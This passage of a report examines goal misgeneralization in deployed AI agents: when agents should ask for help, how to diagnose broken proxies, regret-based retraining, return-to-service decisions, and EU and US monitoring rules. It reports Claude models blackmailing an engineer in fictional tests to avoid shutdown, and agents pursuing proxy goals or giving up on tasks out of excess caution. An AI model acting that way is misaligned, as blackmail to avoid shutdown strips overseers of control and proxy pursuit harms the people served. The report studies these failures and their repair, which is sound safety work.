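These responses all come from outside the agent, but developers can also train the agent itself to stop or ask for help when it is unsure. The argument is that no training set covers every situation, and training can leave the right action undetermined in the situations it omits. Nobody can supervise every action of thousands of agents, so the agents need to recognise such cases themselves, then ask for help or do something harmless until it arrives.

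This approach has some theoretical support. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, under certain assumptions, an agent can come to perform as well as its mentor while the rate at which it asks for help falls towards zero. In practice, the agent has to ask at the right moments, and the CoinRun agents mostly asked after they had missed the coin.

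Language-model agents can become more cautious without retraining. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told agents that they could quit, and should if they could not rule out negative consequences. Safety scores rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The instruction helps when the agent can see a risk, but a refund agent that sees a routine payment would have no reason to quit.

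Cautious agents can interrupt people needlessly or give up on tasks they could have finished. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. The other did not, and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its scores on alignment tests were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of these tasks scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

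The stopping rule can help decide when an agent is asking too many questions. If a wrong action would do 50 units of harm and asking a question does 0.1, asking is worthwhile when it has more than a 0.2% chance of preventing the wrong action. An agent that prevented one such error per 200 questions would easily exceed that threshold, provided that the person answering still reads each question carefully after 199 that made no difference.

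## How is the agent repaired, and who decides that it may return to service?

Once employees have taken over the doubtful refund claims, the shop has time to find out why its agent failed. A wrong diagnosis can lead to a repair that makes things worse. If the agent is pursuing customer satisfaction but its developers conclude that it merely lacks skill, more training may make it better at satisfying customers who have no valid claim. Abdel Sadek and colleagues raise the same concern about advanced systems, which would then use their greater capabilities to pursue the wrong goal.

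### Finding the cause

The shop should first save the exact version of the agent, its instructions, the monitor and the full records of the flagged cases, so that it can still examine them after retraining. It can then work through these checks:

| Possible cause | Check | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty data | Compare the agent's inputs with the original records, correct any errors and rerun the cases | The agent acts correctly once its inputs are right |
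| Outdated monitor | Have people judge a random sample of flagged and unflagged cases | Alarms have risen, but the agent fails no more often than before |
| New policy | Judge the agent's actions by the rules in force when it was trained | The actions were right under the old rules |
| Changed agent | Run the launch version and the current version on the same distinguishing cases | The launch version passes and the current one fails |
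| Lost competence | Score the agent on the proxy as well as on the intended goal | Both scores are low, and errors also occur where the two goals agree |
| Broken proxy | Edit only the proxy, then only the fact that decides the right action | The action follows the proxy in both versions of the agent, and conflicts between proxy and goal have become more common in real cases |

Data faults come first because they are easy to check for and can go unnoticed for a long time. One of the 21 medical AI experts interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) had worked at an institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. A sound model that used those results could have looked broken. If the shop has labelled cases from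 before the fault, it can use counterfactual model testing to estimate how much of the decline the fault explains.

Comparing the current agent with its launch version shows whether the agent or the world has changed. If the launch version fails the same cases, the agent probably learned the proxy in training, and new conditions have exposed it. A shop that rents its model may no longer have access to the launch version, so it should run its canaries at launch and keep the results. If only the monitor is out of date, the shop can recalibrate the monitor or refit its probe without changing the agent.

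Scoring an agent on the proxy goal shows whether it is pursuing the wrong goal or is simply incompetent. The misgeneralizing maze agents studied by Abdel Sadek and colleagues still earned high proxy reward, whereas an agent that could no longer navigate would have done badly at both the proxy goal and the intended one.

A crude program that follows the proxy is a useful comparison. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference could easily come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and holes, so it is weak evidence that the agent was partly pursuing the coin. The researchers also watched the agent run past coins.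 The shop could write a similar program that pays whenever only a refund will satisfy the customer, and see how often the agent's decisions match it.

Finding one cause does not rule out the others. Correcting a faulty date field might improve the agent's results without changing the goal it pursues, so the shop should still run the remaining checks.

### Training on the cases with the most regret

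If the cause is a broken proxy, developers need to train the agent on cases where the proxy and the goal conflict. Minimax-regret training searches for such cases automatically, so nobody has to name the proxy first. Regret is the difference between the best achievable result in a case and the agent's own result:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the case, π is the agent's policy, π′ is any policy, and V is the expected reward for the intended goal.

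In the corridor game, suppose the coin is worth 1. An agent that follows the lamp has a regret of 0 when the lamp and the coin are in the same corridor and 1 when they are not. Ordinary training averages over its levels, and with 1% mismatched levels the average regret is only 0.01. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy with the lowest regret on the worst mix of levels:

minimise over π the value of [max over Λ of G(π; Λ)]

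where Λ is a mix of levels and G(π; Λ) is the average regret over that mix. An adversary, in this case a program that selects training levels, looks for the mix with the highest regret. Against an agent that follows the lamp, it would select only mismatched levels, and the agent could then reduce its regret only by going to the coin.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to this ideal cannot misgeneralize badly. The argument has three steps:

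1. The policy can tell which level it is in, so some policy is the best possible in every level and has zero regret throughout.
2. If training comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the resulting policy has a regret of at most ε in every level.
3. Its average regret over any mix of those levels is therefore also at most ε, however common distinguishing cases become.

The guarantee covers only the levels that the adversary can select, and the bound is slightly weaker when the agent cannot observe everything relevant.

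The adversary looks for high regret rather than low reward because some levels are impossible, for instance when a wall blocks the way to the goal. Every policy gets a low reward in such a level, so an adversary looking for low reward could keep selecting levels that teach the agent nothing. The regret in an impossible level is zero.

The researchers tested the idea in three maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and in the third the agent collected keys to open chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% and also tried 0% and 100%. With ordinary training, agents misgeneralized until the share reached about 10% in the corner and chest games and about 1% in the dish game.

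The regret-based methods stored levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on them repeatedly. A more advanced method also made small random edits to these levels. In the corner game, every regret-based method worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The strongest combination, which used edits and an exact calculation of the best possible score, worked in all three games at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, including one in 100,000.

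Few real tasks allow this exact calculation. The practical alternative is to estimate the best possible score in a level as the highest the agent has ever achieved there. This failed in the chest game. The distinguishing levels had few chests, and agents rarely achieved a high score in them by chance, so estimated regret was too low and the editing method did worse than ordinary training. The same problem could arise with the refund agent. If it always pays insistent customers, its best recorded result on an invalid claim from one of them is no better than its usual result, so its estimated regret is zero.

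The adversary must also be able to reach distinguishing cases. When the original levels included no such cases, the editing method worked only if its edits could create them. The shop's simulator would therefore have to vary the age of the fault and the customer's insistence independently.

Finally, the reward has to be right in those cases. Owens and colleagues describe a widely used algorithm that allocated extra medical care by predicting patients' health costs as a stand-in for their needs. It reduced the number of Black patients eligible for extra care by more than half. Its target was wrong from the start, so this was not goal misgeneralization, and searching for high regret measured in costs would not have revealed the problem.

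### Keeping two interpretations of the goal open

Armstrong and colleagues tried a different repair on their CoinRun agent. Their method, called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), uses new situations without any record of success or failure:

1. The agent trains as usual, with the coin always at the right-hand end, and learns which situations bring a reward.
2. It explores 50 new levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly to the right, and saves images from the first 50 time steps. It receives no reward information.
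3. The algorithm compares the new images with the old ones and produces two candidate reward functions. In this experiment, one rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
4. A "prudent" agent pursues the average of the two. Alternatively, a person looks at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chooses the right one. The agent then trains for 100,000 time steps on the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

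The new levels help because the two interpretations agree throughout the original training. The algorithm can tell them apart only from images that show a coin away from the wall or a wall without a coin.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Advantage over always going right |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 55.50% | None |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
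| ACE after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The last agent also turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent stayed at the far wall, jumping. This supports the view that its goal had changed, not just its skill. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, though. Without results for an agent trained on randomly placed coins with the true reward, it is hard to tell how much of the gap remained. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check whether it would find the right interpretation in other tasks.

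Averaging works in CoinRun because an agent can get the coin and then continue to the right, but the refund agent can't both pay a claim and refuse it. The shop would do better to show an employee two flagged cases, one where the customer is satisfied and one where the agent follows the policy, and ask which result is intended. This still requires a label, but a single label could correct many decisions.

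### Why passing the failed cases is not enough

A simpler repair is to train the agent on the cases it got wrong. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at Anthropic on Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

The researchers first considered three possible causes: safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, training for other skills had produced it, or safety training had not covered such situations. The first two became less likely when further reinforcement learning improved the models' behaviour. They settled mainly on the third, because nearly all the safety training had consisted of chats without tool use. This is a gap in training and not a clear example of a broken proxy, but it raises the same question of whether a repair will work in new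 situations.

The researchers generated about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on them reduced its rate of misbehaviour in the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave good ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the tests, but it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

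A smaller and quite different dataset worked better. In it, the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas, so the model itself had no harmful action to avoid. Three million tokens of this advice matched the test result from 85 million tokens of dilemmas, and the resulting model did better in a broader assessment. The explanations were essential. Without a final step that rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

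The shop could therefore include the reasons for its refund policy in the training examples, along with other tasks in which pleasing someone conflicts with a rule. It is an open question whether this would remove a learned proxy. Anthropic is also cautious about its later experiments, in which automated agents worked on repairs for ten alignment failures. It describes its evaluations as only proxies for real misalignment, and it did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

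The decision to return an agent to service needs fresh distinguishing cases. Suppose the repaired agent is equally likely to have learned the refund policy or only a patch, such as refusing refunds for headphones that failed after 45 days. It would pass the cases used in the repair either way, so a perfect score on them leaves the chance that it learned the policy at 50%. If a patched agent fails 5% of fresh cases and one that learned the policy passes them all, the patched agent would pass 59 independent fresh cases only about 5% of the time. Passing all 59 would therefore raise the chance that the repair worked to about 95%.

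The fresh cases should include valid claims from insistent customers, because the repair may have taught the agent to refuse everyone who insists. They should also cover the other proxies on the watch list.

Monitors lose value in a similar way when developers use them to choose between repairs. Suppose developers try 20 repairs, only one of which works, and use a monitor that clears a faulty agent 20% of the time. If the working repair passes, about four faulty ones will pass with it, so each has about a one-in-five chance of being the one that works. Adding a second monitor with the same error rate and independent errors would raise that chance to about 57%. But if the developers kept revising the agent until it passed the second monitor, passing it would be much weaker evidence that the repair worked. They therefore need at least one monitor and one set of cases that they keep out of training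 and use only for the final decision. Once they have studied the failures in that set, they need a new one for the next repair.

### Who is responsible?

The experts whom Rao and colleagues consulted did not agree on who should decide whether a repaired agent may return to service. Their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Its open questions include who should monitor a system and who should remedy incidents. Participants said it was unclear what should happen after a monitor detects an anomaly, and they wanted agreed baselines and thresholds that would trigger a correction or review.

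The necessary information is often split between organisations. The shop has the refund records, while its model supplier knows how the model was trained and can retrain it. Developers may not learn how customers use their models, and privacy law or trade secrets can prevent either side from sharing information. Participants also pointed to weak incentives to report incidents and asked how far anyone could trust a company's internal compliance checks. This evidence consists of opinions and excerpts from the literature, so it does not show how common each problem is.

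Owens and colleagues found a similar lack of ownership in health care. Nearly all their interviewees knew that models can get worse over time, but none described a well-resourced monitoring plan, even at large academic hospitals. A senior official at one medical centre said that about five years earlier the centre had monitored nothing, and that it had started with a yearly check.

Each group also had reasons to leave the work to another. A computer scientist doubted that researchers should be responsible for deployment. Interviewees said hospital IT departments were too busy maintaining existing systems, and many doubted that clinicians had the time or expertise. Owens and colleagues add that hospitals may benefit from not looking for problems, because it is harder to hold them liable for harm they did not know about. The study is small and all its interviewees did some academic research,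 but it suggests how an alarm could go unanswered even when everyone understands the risk.

One interviewee proposed copying the rules for US hospital laboratories. Each certified laboratory must appoint a director who is responsible for checking tests locally, even those a national regulator has approved. An agent's operator could name one person with the authority to keep the agent out of service, preferably someone outside the team that repaired it. That person could compare the repaired agent's results on new cases with thresholds set before the failure. If they meet the thresholds, the agent could resume work on small refunds, with random audits.

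### Legal duties after deployment

The EU AI Act places most of these duties on the providers of high-risk systems, broadly the companies that put them on the market. Article 72, reproduced on Springlex's page on post-market monitoring (2024), requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and check that the system still complies with the Act.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about them, and to investigate them. Until they have informed the authorities, providers may not change the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, which is another reason to preserve a faulty agent before retraining it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which was open for comment until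 7 November 2025, describes incident reporting as an early-warning system for harmful patterns.

Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those rules and the main requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the monitoring and reporting duties appear to have little practical effect. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

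A repair can create legal duties. The Act will generally exempt high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. A provider that makes such a change will have to bring the system into full compliance, including a conformity assessment. The exemption does not specify whether retraining alone counts as a significant change. For systems already assessed under the Act, Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the system continues to learn and the provider planned the change in advance.

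The Act also gives deployers, the organisations that use these systems, a part in the decision. Once Article 26 applies, they must suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities. The shop's refund agent would probably not be covered by any of these duties, because handling refunds is not a listed high-risk use.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the main regulator of AI models that count as medical devices, but Owens and colleagues note that it has limited jurisdiction over other AI in health care. Under the device rules in force at the end of 2025, manufacturers had 30 days to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated. They had five working days to report events that required urgent action to prevent substantial harm.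 Manufacturers generally needed a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless it followed a change plan that the agency had already authorised.

None of these EU or US rules specifically requires anyone to look for broken proxies. A provider that measures the intended outcome may find one while monitoring performance, but a provider that tracks only average accuracy could overlook a classifier that misses collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains. The problem may also be absent from incident reports, because someone must first connect a patient's injury to the classifier. A legal expert whom Owens and colleagues interviewed expected that connection to be very hard to make, because patients are already ill when they seek care.
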